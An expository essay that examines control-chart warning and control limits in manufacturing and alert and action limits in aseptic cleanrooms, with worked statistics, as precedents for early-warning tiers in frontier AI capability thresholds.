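# Alert and action limits in process monitoring and radiation protection as precedents for AI warning tiers

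## Tiered limits and the argument for using them on AI

A warning tier is a value that an operator sets in advance, below the level of real concern, along with a planned response to any reading past it. Several older fields use such tiers in pairs. Factories plot measurements of their output against a warning limit and, further out, a control limit. Makers of sterile drugs count the microbes in their clean rooms against an alert level and an action limit. In radiation protection, a worker's dose passes an investigation level before it reaches the legal dose limit. Since late 2023, developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have published limits on what their models may be able to do before extra safeguards become necessary, and some have added an earlier tier below them. Researchers who write about such limits often look to nuclear power and aviation for precedents.

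Tiered limits work in much the same way across fields. An operator monitors a quantity, such as a colony count, a dose or a test score. If a reading passes the lower tier, the operator must investigate, for example by repeating the measurement and finding out why the value has moved. If it passes the upper tier, the operator must act, for example by stopping the work or adding protection. The operator writes down both responses before anyone takes a reading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company has strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, and that setting a criterion beforehand makes this harder. The paper also identifies a drawback, since a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

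The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes much the same pattern for AI. According to the brief, all the developers' frameworks contain preset thresholds that mark when a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

### False alarms and missed warnings

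A household smoke alarm shows why any such tier is hard to place. Suppose a family sets its kitchen alarm to react to very little smoke, and burnt toast sets it off on one morning in twenty, or about 18 times a year. If a real fire breaks out once in thirty years, the family will hear more than 500 false alarms for each true one, and somebody will probably have taken out the battery long before the fire. Setting the alarm to react only to thick smoke stops these false alarms, but it gives a fire longer to spread before anyone is warned, and a smouldering cable may never trip the alarm. With the same sensor, the family can reduce false alarms only by missing more fires, because burnt toast and a fire that has just started give off much the same smoke.

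A second tier eases the trade-off between catching problems early and avoiding false alarms. In a house, for example, a little smoke could switch on a lamp in the hall, and a lot of smoke could sound a siren and call the fire brigade. A false alarm from the lamp only sends someone to look in the kitchen, so the family can set its threshold low and catch fires early. A needless visit from the fire brigade wastes much more time and effort, so the siren's threshold should be higher, where false alarms are rare. The arrangement can still fail if the lamp comes on every morning and people stop looking, or if a fire grows from the lamp's threshold to the siren's before anyone can walk down the hall.

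### Capability evaluations and capability thresholds

Developers have to estimate how much an AI model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a power grid, because no instrument measures it. They do this with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common ways of using these evaluations, which differ widely in cost and realism.

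The least demanding method is to run the new model on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and compare its scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. This takes days. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, testers look for a specific skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to serious harm. For example, if a lack of laboratory skill keeps novices from making biological weapons, the testers check whether the model can help a novice complete a laboratory protocol. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying. The most realistic method is a simulation in which novices attempt a safe version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. These studies take so many resources that the Frontier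 Model Forum doubts whether developers could run one for every model.

The result of any of these tests depends on how hard the testers try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better supporting tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A test can therefore show that a model is able to do at least a certain amount, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't do more.

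A capability threshold is a level of ability at which, without added safeguards, a developer expects serious harm to become possible. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reaching the threshold does not mean that a model has harmed anybody or ever will. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the next step as an "if-then" structure, in which if the model has the dangerous ability, then the developer has to decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

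The threshold is therefore set on ability, although the concern is harm. Koessler and colleagues treat both training computation and ability as proxies for risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Training computation is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only as a first filter. Ability is a closer proxy. Everyone cares most about risk itself, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier models. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

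A developer would want a signal before a model reaches the threshold partly because testing is periodic, and a model may improve a good deal between two rounds of tests. Running the tests and building safeguards also take time. Waiting until just before release isn't always safe either. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some abilities can cause trouble before a model is released, for instance if the model takes unexpected actions on its own in a test, or if a capable adversary steals it during training.

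A warning can also come too early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that AI advances so fast that developers can hardly anticipate which safeguards will suit abilities far beyond today's. A warning is therefore useful when developers know which safeguards to build and still have time to build them. Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running what it calls early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached one of its thresholds. The company now calls the lower tier the alert threshold. Barnett and Thiergart call the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability a "safety buffer."

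### What AI researchers have taken from other industries

Koessler and colleagues made the fullest early attempt to apply such limits from other industries to AI. Their examples are mostly limits on estimated risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits in this way and attach a different duty to each band. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable".

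They recommended that an AI company first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities would push the risk past that point and set its capability thresholds there, rather than simply copy these figures. The company would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The risk limits would inform those decisions but not settle them, because the estimates behind the limits are so uncertain. American nuclear regulators provide a partial precedent for this indirect use, since they consult general safety goals when they judge whether plants need new requirements.

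Others have been more wary of the comparison. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the OECD's AI unit brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several other organisations. The OECD's account of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, puts the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier models are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that the risks are hard to estimate because the models are general-purpose. Some countered that the nuclear industry was also new when people there started to discuss thresholds.

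That reply has some force, but it deals with the novelty of AI better than with its generality. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study*, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe as the first large-scale use of its methods. The analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This method doesn't require a long record of meltdowns, but it does require a list of the ways in which the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think that no such list is possible for frontier models, because people use them for almost anything, in settings that nobody has fully specified. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nuclear engineers can often draw on failure rates for individual components, whereas estimates for AI rely on expert opinion,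 and that AI developers have to worry about deliberate misuse far more than aircraft makers do.

Much of this disagreement is about putting a probability on disaster. The tiers used in factories, clean rooms and radiation workplaces apply to measured quantities, so people can respond to a high reading without first calculating the chance of a catastrophe. A capability threshold is similar, because the developer compares test results with a preset level of ability. Alert and action limits are therefore a closer model for AI than aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, if the conditions that make them work also hold for AI.

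### The argument in four premises

Older fields rely on tiered limits, and the argument from precedent is that AI developers can therefore rely on them too. This inference depends on the following premises.

1. The monitored quantity has a known normal range, and the people who read it know how large their error may be.
2. Enough time passes between the lower tier and the upper tier for the operator to respond.
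3. The response can restore the normal state.
4. The operator owes the response, and someone besides the operator can check it.

A factory knows from its past output how much measurements vary when nothing is wrong, so a value well outside that range suggests that something has changed. Knowing the measurement error is just as important, because otherwise instrument error will trigger a tier set close to the normal range as often as real changes in the process do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar basis for judging risk in most mature safety-critical industries, which check their systems against preset criteria within a stable baseline. To apply this approach to AI, a developer needs to know what scores to expect from a model when nothing is wrong, and how far a score may differ from what the model could do if someone tried harder to draw out its abilities.

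The premise about time requires the gap between the tiers to outlast the whole response. After the monitored quantity passes the lower tier, the operator may have to wait for the next scheduled reading, then confirm and analyse it, and only then begin the remedy. In AI, such a gap may not exist at all. Barnett and Thiergart write that a safety buffer assumes that milder, measurable abilities appear before the dangerous ones and that evaluators detect the milder ones in time. They consider both assumptions poorly supported.

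When counts in a clean room exceed the limit, staff can find the source of the contamination and remove it. The counts then fall, and the same tiers can be used again. The third premise requires an equivalent in AI, which could mean restoring the model's earlier level of ability, or keeping the ability and adding safeguards to restore the earlier level of risk. Developers' frameworks are mostly designed to restore the earlier level of risk.

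A limit does little if the operator can see the reading and decide not to respond. Outside checking guards against this, but it requires a limit that two people would apply in the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep the teams that assess models separate from the teams that build them, but both teams work for the same company, so this separation does not provide the outside check that the argument requires. The argument also assumes that everyone knows what the operator must do in response, but the OECD account of the summit session lists what should happen once a model crosses a threshold among its open questions.

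## Control and warning limits in statistical process control

In statistical process control, factory staff compare each new measurement of a process with earlier measurements of the same process. The main tool for this is the control chart. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched it in a memorandum in May 1924 and published a book on the method in 1931, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the American standards agency NIST. Control charts are the purest case of the first premise in the argument from precedent, because their limits come only from the known normal range of the process.

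### Common and special causes

Suppose a plant fills bags with 500 grams of flour. No two bags weigh exactly the same, because raw materials, humidity, machines and people all vary a little, and measurement adds some variation too. The University of Auckland's *Control Charts* explains these sources of variation with the example of layers on computer chips. Shewhart called these chance causes, and most people now call them common causes. They affect every bag, and none is large enough to be worth tracing. A special cause, which Shewhart called an assignable cause, is a particular change, such as a worn nozzle or a wrong setting, that staff can usually find and remove.

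If staff mistake a special cause for common variation, the worn nozzle goes on overfilling bags. Mistaking common variation for a special cause also does harm, though less obviously. Suppose one bag comes out 6 grams heavy by chance, and the operator turns the machine down by 6 grams. The setting was right before, so now it is 6 grams too low and the next bag will probably be light. An operator who corrects every deviation like this doubles the variance of the weights, because each bag's error is now its own random error minus the previous bag's. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who did much to spread Shewhart's ideas, called this tampering. To reduce common-cause variation, the plant has to change the process itself, for example by buying a better machine.

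### Building a control chart

The plant first decides what to measure and how often. Here, an operator takes four bags in a row every hour and plots their average weight. Bags filled within seconds of each other share the same conditions, so a special cause will usually show up as a difference between one hour's sample and another's. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, recommend choosing samples on this principle, which engineers call rational subgrouping.

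Staff then collect a baseline while the process is running normally. Shewhart's rule of thumb was that people could rarely call a process stable until at least 25 samples of four had been in control. The plant calculates its limits from these 100 bags as follows.

1. The mean of all the weights is 500 grams, which becomes the centre line of the chart.
2. The standard deviation of a single bag, a measure of its typical distance from the mean, is 4 grams. Staff calculate it within each sample and average the 25 results, with a small correction for sample size. If they pooled all 100 bags instead, any drift during the baseline would inflate the figure and make the limits too wide.
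3. An average of four bags varies less than a single bag does. Its standard deviation is 4 grams divided by the square root of 4, or 2 grams.
4. The warning limits lie two of these standard deviations from the centre, at 496 and 504 grams. The control limits lie three away, at 494 and 506 grams.

Statisticians write the standard deviation as the Greek letter sigma, so they call these two-sigma and three-sigma limits.

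Next, staff check the baseline samples against the new limits. If a sample falls outside and they find a special cause for it, they discard the sample and recalculate the limits. NIST calls this work Phase I. It takes judgement, since discarding valid samples biases the estimates. Zwetsloot and colleagues think most of what people learn about a process comes from this phase. In Phase II the limits stay fixed, and the operator compares each new sample with them.

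If an hourly average is later 507 grams, staff follow a written out-of-control action plan to look for the cause. Some plants would stop the machine, while others would only watch it more closely. An average of 505 grams lies between the warning limit and the control limit, and the operator might immediately weigh another four bags.

After that, the plant should seldom change the limits. NIST accepts changing them after a major change to the process, or after at least 30 more data points with no known process change. If the plant kept updating the limits to fit the latest data, the chart would no longer compare the present with the past.

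### Control limits and specification limits

Control limits depend only on how the process normally behaves, while specification limits depend on what somebody needs from the product, such as the range of weights a supermarket will accept. Specification limits apply to each bag, whereas the control limits on this chart apply to averages of four bags. A process can therefore meet either kind of limit and fail the other.

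Suppose the supermarket accepts only bags between 492 and 508 grams. These limits are two standard deviations of a single bag from the mean, so if the weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 4.6% of bags, or one in 22, fail. The hourly averages can still stay between 494 and 506 grams week after week, with the process in control. According to NIST, being in control means only that the process is predictable. The bad bags have no special cause for staff to find, so the plant has to improve the process itself to get better bags.

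Another buyer might accept anything from 476 to 524 grams. If a worn nozzle then raises the mean weight to 508 grams, most hourly averages will lie above the control limit of 506, and the chart will signal almost immediately. The process is out of control, but almost every bag is still acceptable to the buyer, because only about 3 in 100,000 weigh more than 524 grams.

Engineers compare the two kinds of limit with an index called process capability, a term unrelated to the capabilities of AI models. They divide the width of the specification by six times the standard deviation of individual items. The supermarket's specification gives 16/24, or 0.67, and the other buyer's gives 48/24, or 2. For a centred process with normally distributed data, NIST gives a reject rate of 0.27% at an index of 1 and about 2 per billion at an index of 2. An AI capability threshold is closer to a specification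 limit than to a control limit, because developers set it by the harm they expect, not by the scores their models usually get.

### How often a chart signals

The average run length is the mean number of samples taken before a chart signals. It should be long while the process is stable and short after something has changed. For a basic chart, it equals one divided by the chance that a single sample falls outside the limits. With normally distributed data and a stable process, that chance is 0.27% at three sigma, which gives an average run length of about 370. At two sigma, the chance is 4.6% and the average run length is about 22. If the flour plant runs day and night, its control limits will produce a false alarm about once every 15 days, and its warning limits about one a day.

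Individual waits vary widely around these averages. The first false alarm at the control limits occurs within 39 samples about one time in ten.

Suppose a part wears out and the mean rises from 500 to 502 grams, a shift of one standard deviation of the hourly average, and stays there. The upper control limit is now only two standard deviations above the mean, so about 2.3% of samples exceed it. On average the chart takes 44 samples to signal, or nearly two days, and one time in ten it takes more than 100. The warning limit would detect the same shift after about six samples on average. Acting on every warning would therefore spare the plant a day and a half of overfilled bags, but when the process was running normally, staff would search for a nonexistent fault almost daily.

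Many research papers assume an average run length of 200 or 370 for a stable process, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing the figure by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed one. They mention a scheme for monitoring mosquitoes that carry dengue, whose designers allowed ten years between false alarms.

Real charts also depart from the textbook figures. Limits calculated from a short baseline are uncertain, and a plant would need an impractically large baseline to match the theoretical performance. The distribution of the data also affects how often a stable process crosses a limit. If a product has 0.8 defects on average and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a stable process exceeds the upper three-sigma limit 0.9% of the time, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*. That is nearly seven times the rate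 for normal data. Skewed colony counts cause similar problems in clean rooms.

False alarms also add up across charts. A plant with 100 independent charts, each with three-sigma limits, will get at least one false alarm in about 24% of its sampling rounds. Bzik, writing for the standards body ASTM International, argues that ordinary practice fails when so many charts run at once. He suggests combining variables into fewer charts and widening the limits for any variables still plotted individually.

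### Run rules

A basic chart responds only to the latest sample. If the hourly averages were 503, 502, 503 and 503 grams, none would pass even the warning limit, although together they suggest that the mean has risen. Run rules let staff act on such patterns. The best-known set comes from a committee at the Western Electric Company, which published it in a handbook in 1956, as Gaber (2021), in *Adjusting external calibration intervals for auxiliary devices in testing laboratories*, recounts. Under these rules, a chart signals when it shows any of the following:

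- one point beyond three sigma
- two of the last three points beyond two sigma, on the same side
- four of the last five points beyond one sigma, on the same side
- eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line.

Users often add rules for trends, such as six points in a row that rise or fall.

Under the two-of-three rule, two warnings close together are about as strong a sign of trouble as one point beyond the control limit. A stable process puts at least two of three points beyond the upper warning limit about 0.15% of the time, close to the 0.135% chance of one point beyond the upper control limit. The one-sigma rule helps detect small shifts. After the mean has risen by one standard deviation, half of all points lie above the upper one-sigma line, and the chance that at least four of any five do so rises from about 0.3% to 19%.

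Each extra rule also gives a stable process another way to trigger a false alarm. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) calculates how often these alarms occur using a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Here the state is the information about recent points needed to apply the rules, and each new sample moves the chart to another state with a known probability until it reaches an alarm. With the Western Electric rules, a stable process gives a false alarm about every 92 samples, a figure NIST takes from the paper. In the flour plant, that means a false alarm every four days instead of every 15.

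NIST lets users decide whether the extra sensitivity is worth this drawback. Some users add the rules but put less effort into troubleshooting the resulting signals, which amounts to a lower tier with a less intensive response.

### CUSUM and EWMA charts

Two later designs accumulate evidence from many samples in a single number. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. Its user chooses the smallest shift worth detecting and subtracts half of it from each sample's deviation, so that ordinary variation tends to cancel out. For the flour plant, the upper CUSUM could follow this rule:

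new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + hourly average − 500 − 1)

The 1 gram is half of the 2-gram shift the plant wants to catch. While the mean stays at 500 grams, each sample takes away 1 gram on average, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the mean rises to 502 grams, each sample adds about 1 gram and the sum climbs. The chart signals when the sum passes a decision limit, which users commonly set at four or five standard deviations, or 8 to 10 grams here. If every sample averaged exactly 502 grams, the sum would pass the 10-gram limit on the 11th sample. With random variation, it takes 10.4 samples on average.

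The table gives the mean number of samples before a signal. The CUSUM figures and nearly all the three-sigma figures come from NIST. The two-sigma figures follow from the normal distribution.

| Lasting rise in the mean, in standard deviations | Three-sigma limits | Two-sigma limits | CUSUM for increases, decision limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 22 | 930 |
| 1 | 44 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
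| 2 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

This CUSUM detects only increases. A plant that runs a second one for decreases will get a false alarm about every 465 samples, which is less often than with three-sigma limits. The pair would also detect a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as those limits do. Both improvements come from using earlier samples, which a basic chart ignores.

A basic chart can detect a large shift sooner than a CUSUM. In one of NIST's worked examples, the mean jumps by about four standard deviations at the thirteenth sample. The CUSUM signals at the fourteenth, but the thirteenth average is already well beyond the three-sigma limit, so a basic chart would have signaled one sample earlier. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a basic chart alongside an accumulating one.

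The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts proposed in 1959, gives the most weight to the latest sample and steadily less to older ones:

new EWMA = λ × latest value + (1 − λ) × old EWMA

The weight λ (lambda) usually lies between 0.2 and 0.3. At λ = 1, the chart is the same as a basic chart. Averaging smooths out random variation, so the limits can be narrower. Their width is that of the basic chart's limits multiplied by the square root of λ/(2 − λ), which is 0.42 at λ = 0.3.

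NIST applies this to 20 readings from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.05. Three-sigma limits for single readings would lie near 44 and 56, while the EWMA limits lie at 47.4 and 52.6. Towards the end, the EWMA climbs from 49.3 to 51.9. It stays inside its limits but shows a clear upward trend, even though no single reading passes a two-sigma warning limit. The British Standards Institution's *Control Charts: EWMA Control Charts*, part of the international standard ISO 7870, gives these charts the same basic objective as Shewhart charts and recommends them where small shifts matter.

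On these charts, each value depends on earlier samples, so the chance of an alarm can change during a run, and a single false-alarm probability no longer describes performance. *Alarm rates for quality control charts* (1995) explains that the simple link between false-alarm probability and average run length holds only for basic Shewhart charts.

### Warning and action limits in Britain

British statisticians developed similar charts at almost the same time. Shaw, in *Statistical Process Control*, dates Bernard Dudding's work to the late 1920s and names BS 600 (1935) as the British Standards Institution's first standard on quality control. Egon Pearson, who had developed the modern theory of hypothesis testing with Jerzy Neyman, wrote the standard. Dudding and Jennett's *Quality Control Charts* (1942) revised part of it.

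The British charts had two lines on each side of the centre, an inner warning limit and an outer action limit, and their designers set both by probability. A stable process should cross the action limit on a given side once in 1,000 samples, which for normal data puts the limit 3.09 standard deviations from the centre. Accounts of the British system usually put the chance of crossing the warning limit at 1 in 40 on each side, or 1.96 standard deviations. According to NIST, British statisticians generally prefer limits set by probability, while Americans usually use three standard deviations whether or not the data are normal.

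An operator who sees one sample beyond a warning limit can take another immediately, which requires weighing only four more bags, and act only if that sample is also beyond the same limit. In a stable process, the chance that two given samples both fall beyond that limit is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600, so acting on a repeated warning adds few false alarms.

Later British standards kept both action and warning lines but moved them slightly. The contents of the British Standards Institution's *BS 5700* (1984) still include the position of the two lines. Tables in the institution's *BS 5701-3* use probabilities of 0.00135 (about 1 in 740) for action limits and 0.0228 (about 1 in 44) for warning limits, which are the chances of passing three and two sigma on one side. The older figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 40 were therefore a convention that the standards body could change while keeping both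 tiers.

### Probability statements or economic rules

For normal data, a limit at 3.09 standard deviations hardly differs from one at 3. Statisticians have argued much more about what such a limit means. In the hypothesis-testing view, a control chart is a test of the assumption that nothing has changed, and a point beyond the control limit is grounds for rejecting that assumption, with a known error rate. Baudin (2024) defends this view against the consultant Donald Wheeler, who denies that a control chart is a significance test. Baudin replies that "it walks and quacks like one". He points out that the 0.27% false-alarm rate assumes independent measurements from the same normal distribution. He also says he has never seen a factory where operators routinely update control charts the way training courses describe.

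The other view is that three sigma is an economic rule of thumb. Looking for a special cause takes time, and overlooking one also loses time. Shewhart thought three sigma struck a reasonable balance in practice, and the title of his 1931 book begins "Economic Control". Oregon State University Extension likewise says the charts were invented mainly for economic reasons, since chasing false alarms wastes resources. Deming went further and objected to attaching any exact error rate to a control limit, because no real process is perfectly stable.

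Shewhart's own writing partly supports both sides. In 1931 he justified three-sigma limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at most one-ninth of the values, about 11%, lie beyond them. By 1939 he also gave a figure of 0.003 for normal data, as Zwetsloot and colleagues report. The difference matters a good deal when planning a response, because false alarms in 11% of samples would come about every nine hours in the flour plant, while false alarms in 0.3% would come about every two weeks.

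Wheeler argues that three-sigma limits suit data with almost any distribution, because a stable process will nearly always stay within them. Zwetsloot and colleagues object that his argument considers only false alarms. With strongly skewed data, the lower limit may be so far out that it detects almost nothing, and the chart may signal more often when the process is stable than after certain shifts. They prefer limits based on the actual distribution of the data. Their position seems stronger, since a limit with few false alarms is of little use as a warning if it also misses real changes.

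William Woodall, who co-authored both the 1987 calculation and the 2024 advice, tried to resolve some of the wider dispute in a review published in 2000. He described the disagreements as frequent and often very intense, and hoped that resolving some of them would improve communication between practitioners and researchers. According to the 2024 paper, the normal assumption is inappropriate in Phase I, when people are still finding out whether the process is stable, but can be a useful approximation in Phase II for judging how well a chart performs. On that reading, an average run length of 370 helps an engineer choose between two charts, but it is a poor forecast of how many false alarms a particular factory will get.

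The economic view is easier to apply to AI, because a developer could set a warning tier by comparing the cost of a needless investigation with the cost of a late one, without knowing the exact error rate. But the developer would still need a stable baseline. Even Chebyshev's inequality, the least demanding justification Shewhart offered, assumes a fixed mean and standard deviation.

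## Alert levels and action limits in sterile drug manufacture

The safest way to make a sterile drug is to seal it in its container and then sterilise both together, usually with heat or radiation. Many drugs would not survive this, so their makers sterilise the drug, the container and the stopper separately and combine them in very clean air, a method called aseptic processing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in its 2004 guidance, *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing*, that no later step sterilises the product in its final container. A microbe that falls into a vial during filling can therefore end up in a patient.

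The European Commission's *Manufacture of Sterile Medicinal Products* (2022) contains the European rules on alert levels and action limits. It is usually called Annex 1 because it is the first annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. Most of it took effect in August 2023. Canada uses the same monitoring rules, which Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* sets out in plainer wording.

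According to the glossary of Annex 1, an alert level gives early warning that a room may be drifting from its normal, validated condition. A result above it calls for scrutiny and follow-up, but not necessarily corrective action. A result above an action limit calls for an investigation and corrective action based on the findings.

### Cleanroom grades and sampling methods

Annex 1 sorts cleanrooms into four grades. Grade A is the small zone where open containers and sterile product meet, and for aseptic filling it usually sits inside a grade B room. Grades C and D are for less critical steps, such as preparing solutions that staff will filter later. The main source of microbes is people, who shed them continuously even when they wear sterile gowns. Plants use several methods to find these microbes:

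- An active air sampler draws a measured volume of air, often a cubic metre, onto a plate of nutrient jelly.
- A settle plate is an open dish, 90 mm across, which catches whatever falls into it over a period of up to four hours.
- Staff press contact plates against flat surfaces and gowns, and swab surfaces that are irregular.
- Operators press the gloved fingers of both hands onto plates.

The laboratory incubates the plates and counts the colonies that grow. It records each colony as one colony-forming unit (cfu), even if the colony grew from a clump of microbes. Annex 1 sets the following maximum action limits.

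| Grade | Air, cfu per cubic metre | Settle plate, cfu per 4 hours | Contact plate, cfu | Glove print, cfu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No growth | No growth | No growth | No growth |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 25 | None set |
| D | 200 | 100 | 50 | None set |

The FDA's figures are similar but not identical. The agency uses the international ISO classes, which sort rooms by the number of particles in the air, and ISO 5 is roughly grade A. It recommends action levels for air of 1 cfu per cubic metre in ISO 5, 7 in ISO 6, 10 in ISO 7 and 100 in ISO 8, and says that ISO 5 samples should normally contain no microbes. A manufacturer may use other levels if its operation or method of analysis makes them more appropriate.

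An older version of Annex 1, also entitled *Manufacture of sterile medicinal products*, set a less strict limit for grade A, an average of less than 1 cfu. One colony on ten plates is an average of 0.1, so a manufacturer could argue that it had met the limit. An article in Pharmaceutical Technology, *The Future of Pharmaceutical Environmental Monitoring in Europe* (2022), supports the change to zero because it removes this ambiguity.

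A limit of zero also rules out a lower alert level, so Annex 1 calls for alert levels in grade A only for total particles, which an electronic counter measures within minutes. The action limit there is 3,520 particles of at least half a micrometre per cubic metre. Counters run throughout critical work in grade A and set off an alarm when a reading passes the alert level, but they cannot distinguish microbes from dust. *Aseptic Processing Environments*, chapter 1116 of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a compendium of drug standards, explains that people shed particles and microbes together at a fairly steady rate, whereas machines shed particles without microbes. A rise in the particle count may therefore come from microbial contamination or only from machine wear, such as a worn bearing.

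### Who sets each tier and what each one requires

The regulator sets the maximum for each action limit, and the manufacturer may choose a stricter one. The European Commission says its numerical limits are minimum requirements based on regulators' experience of past problems that affected patients. The manufacturer sets the alert levels itself, initially from the results of qualification (the tests that show a new cleanroom performs as designed), and periodically reviews them against routine data. An alert level therefore resembles a control limit, while an action limit is closer to a specification limit.

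Suppose the air in a grade C room normally contains about 4 cfu per cubic metre. The action limit is 100, so contamination could rise 25-fold without exceeding it. An alert level of 10 would reveal the change much sooner. Earlier detection is the main benefit of basing the alert level on the room's own record, because two rooms of the same grade may have very different normal counts.

Under Annex 1, the manufacturer must also look for trends, much as a factory applies run rules to a control chart. Health Canada lists the ones that the monitoring procedure should cover:

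- a growing number of results above either tier
- consecutive results above an alert level
- isolated results above an action limit that recur and may share a cause, such as one after every maintenance visit
- changes in the type or number of microbes, or one species becoming predominant.

The type of microbe can matter even when every count is low. Bacteria from human skin suggest a problem with gowning or with how operators move, and spore-forming bacteria can survive many disinfectants. Laboratories must identify to species level every microbe they find in grade A and B areas. In grades C and D, they identify microbes in cases such as when a count passes an alert level or action limit, and often enough to know which species are usually present.

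After an alert, staff must assess the result, follow it up, and consider whether to investigate or correct something before the room deteriorates further. They might check the cleaning records and decide nothing more is needed. If a result exceeds the action limit, the plant's procedures must require a root cause investigation, an assessment of the possible effect on the product, and corrective and preventive action. USP suggests investigators check maintenance and cleaning records, unusual events, temperature and humidity, and the training of the people involved.

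### Setting an alert level from colony counts

Annex 1 does not prescribe a formula for alert levels. Suppose a plant has exposed 200 settle plates at one position in a grade B room over several months of normal work. Of these, 121 grew nothing, 61 grew one colony, 15 grew two and 3 grew three. The mean is 0.5 colonies per plate, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the action limit is 5.

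The simplest method is to set the alert level two standard deviations above the mean, like the warning limit on a control chart, which gives 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9. Colonies are counted in whole numbers, so any plate with two or more exceeds this level. If the counts followed a normal distribution, about 2% of plates, or four or five of the 200, would exceed it. But 18 plates (9%) did, although nothing was wrong with the room.

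The discrepancy arises because counts this low are strongly skewed. They fit a Poisson distribution much better, and its formula gives almost exactly the observed rate:

1. The chance of no colonies is e^(−0.5), or 0.607.
2. The chance of exactly one colony is 0.5 × 0.607, or 0.303.
3. The chance of two or more is 1 − 0.607 − 0.303, or 0.090.

With 20 such plates per shift, the plant would get nearly two false alerts every shift. It could instead respond only when two plates in a row exceed the level. In a stable room, that happens with about 1 in 120 pairs if the plates are independent.

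The plant can also set the alert level at a percentile. Staff sort the 200 plates from lowest to highest count and find the value that, say, 95% of them do not exceed. The 190th plate has two colonies, so the alert level is 2 and a plate exceeds it with three or more. Three of the 200 plates (1.5%) did. The plant can't get a false-alert rate of exactly 5% because colony counts are whole numbers.

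The percentile method doesn't assume any particular distribution, but it needs a lot of data. The 99th percentile of these plates is 3 colonies, but it would have been 2 if one of the three highest plates had grown one colony fewer. An alert level should not depend on a single colony, so a plant with only a few dozen plates per position would do better to fit a distribution or combine similar positions.

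The Poisson model assumes that colonies arrive independently and at a constant average rate, but cleanrooms often violate both assumptions. Microbes arrive in groups on flakes of skin, and some shifts involve more people and more manual work than others. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the average rate vary from plate to plate. If the mean is m, the variance is m + m²/k, where a smaller k means more variation. With a mean of 0.5 and k = 0.5, the variance is 1, twice the Poisson value. The table compares two stable rooms that both average 0.5 colonies per plate.

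| Colonies on a plate | Poisson, variance 0.5 | Negative binomial, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 4 or more | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| 5 or more | 0.02% | 1.0% |

If the plant used the Poisson model in the more variable room and responded to three or more colonies, it would get more than three times as many false alerts as it expected. To reduce false alerts to 1%, it would have to respond only to five or more colonies, and five is only one short of the six that would exceed the action limit. The plant could accept more false alerts or make the room less variable, for example by standardising how operators work.

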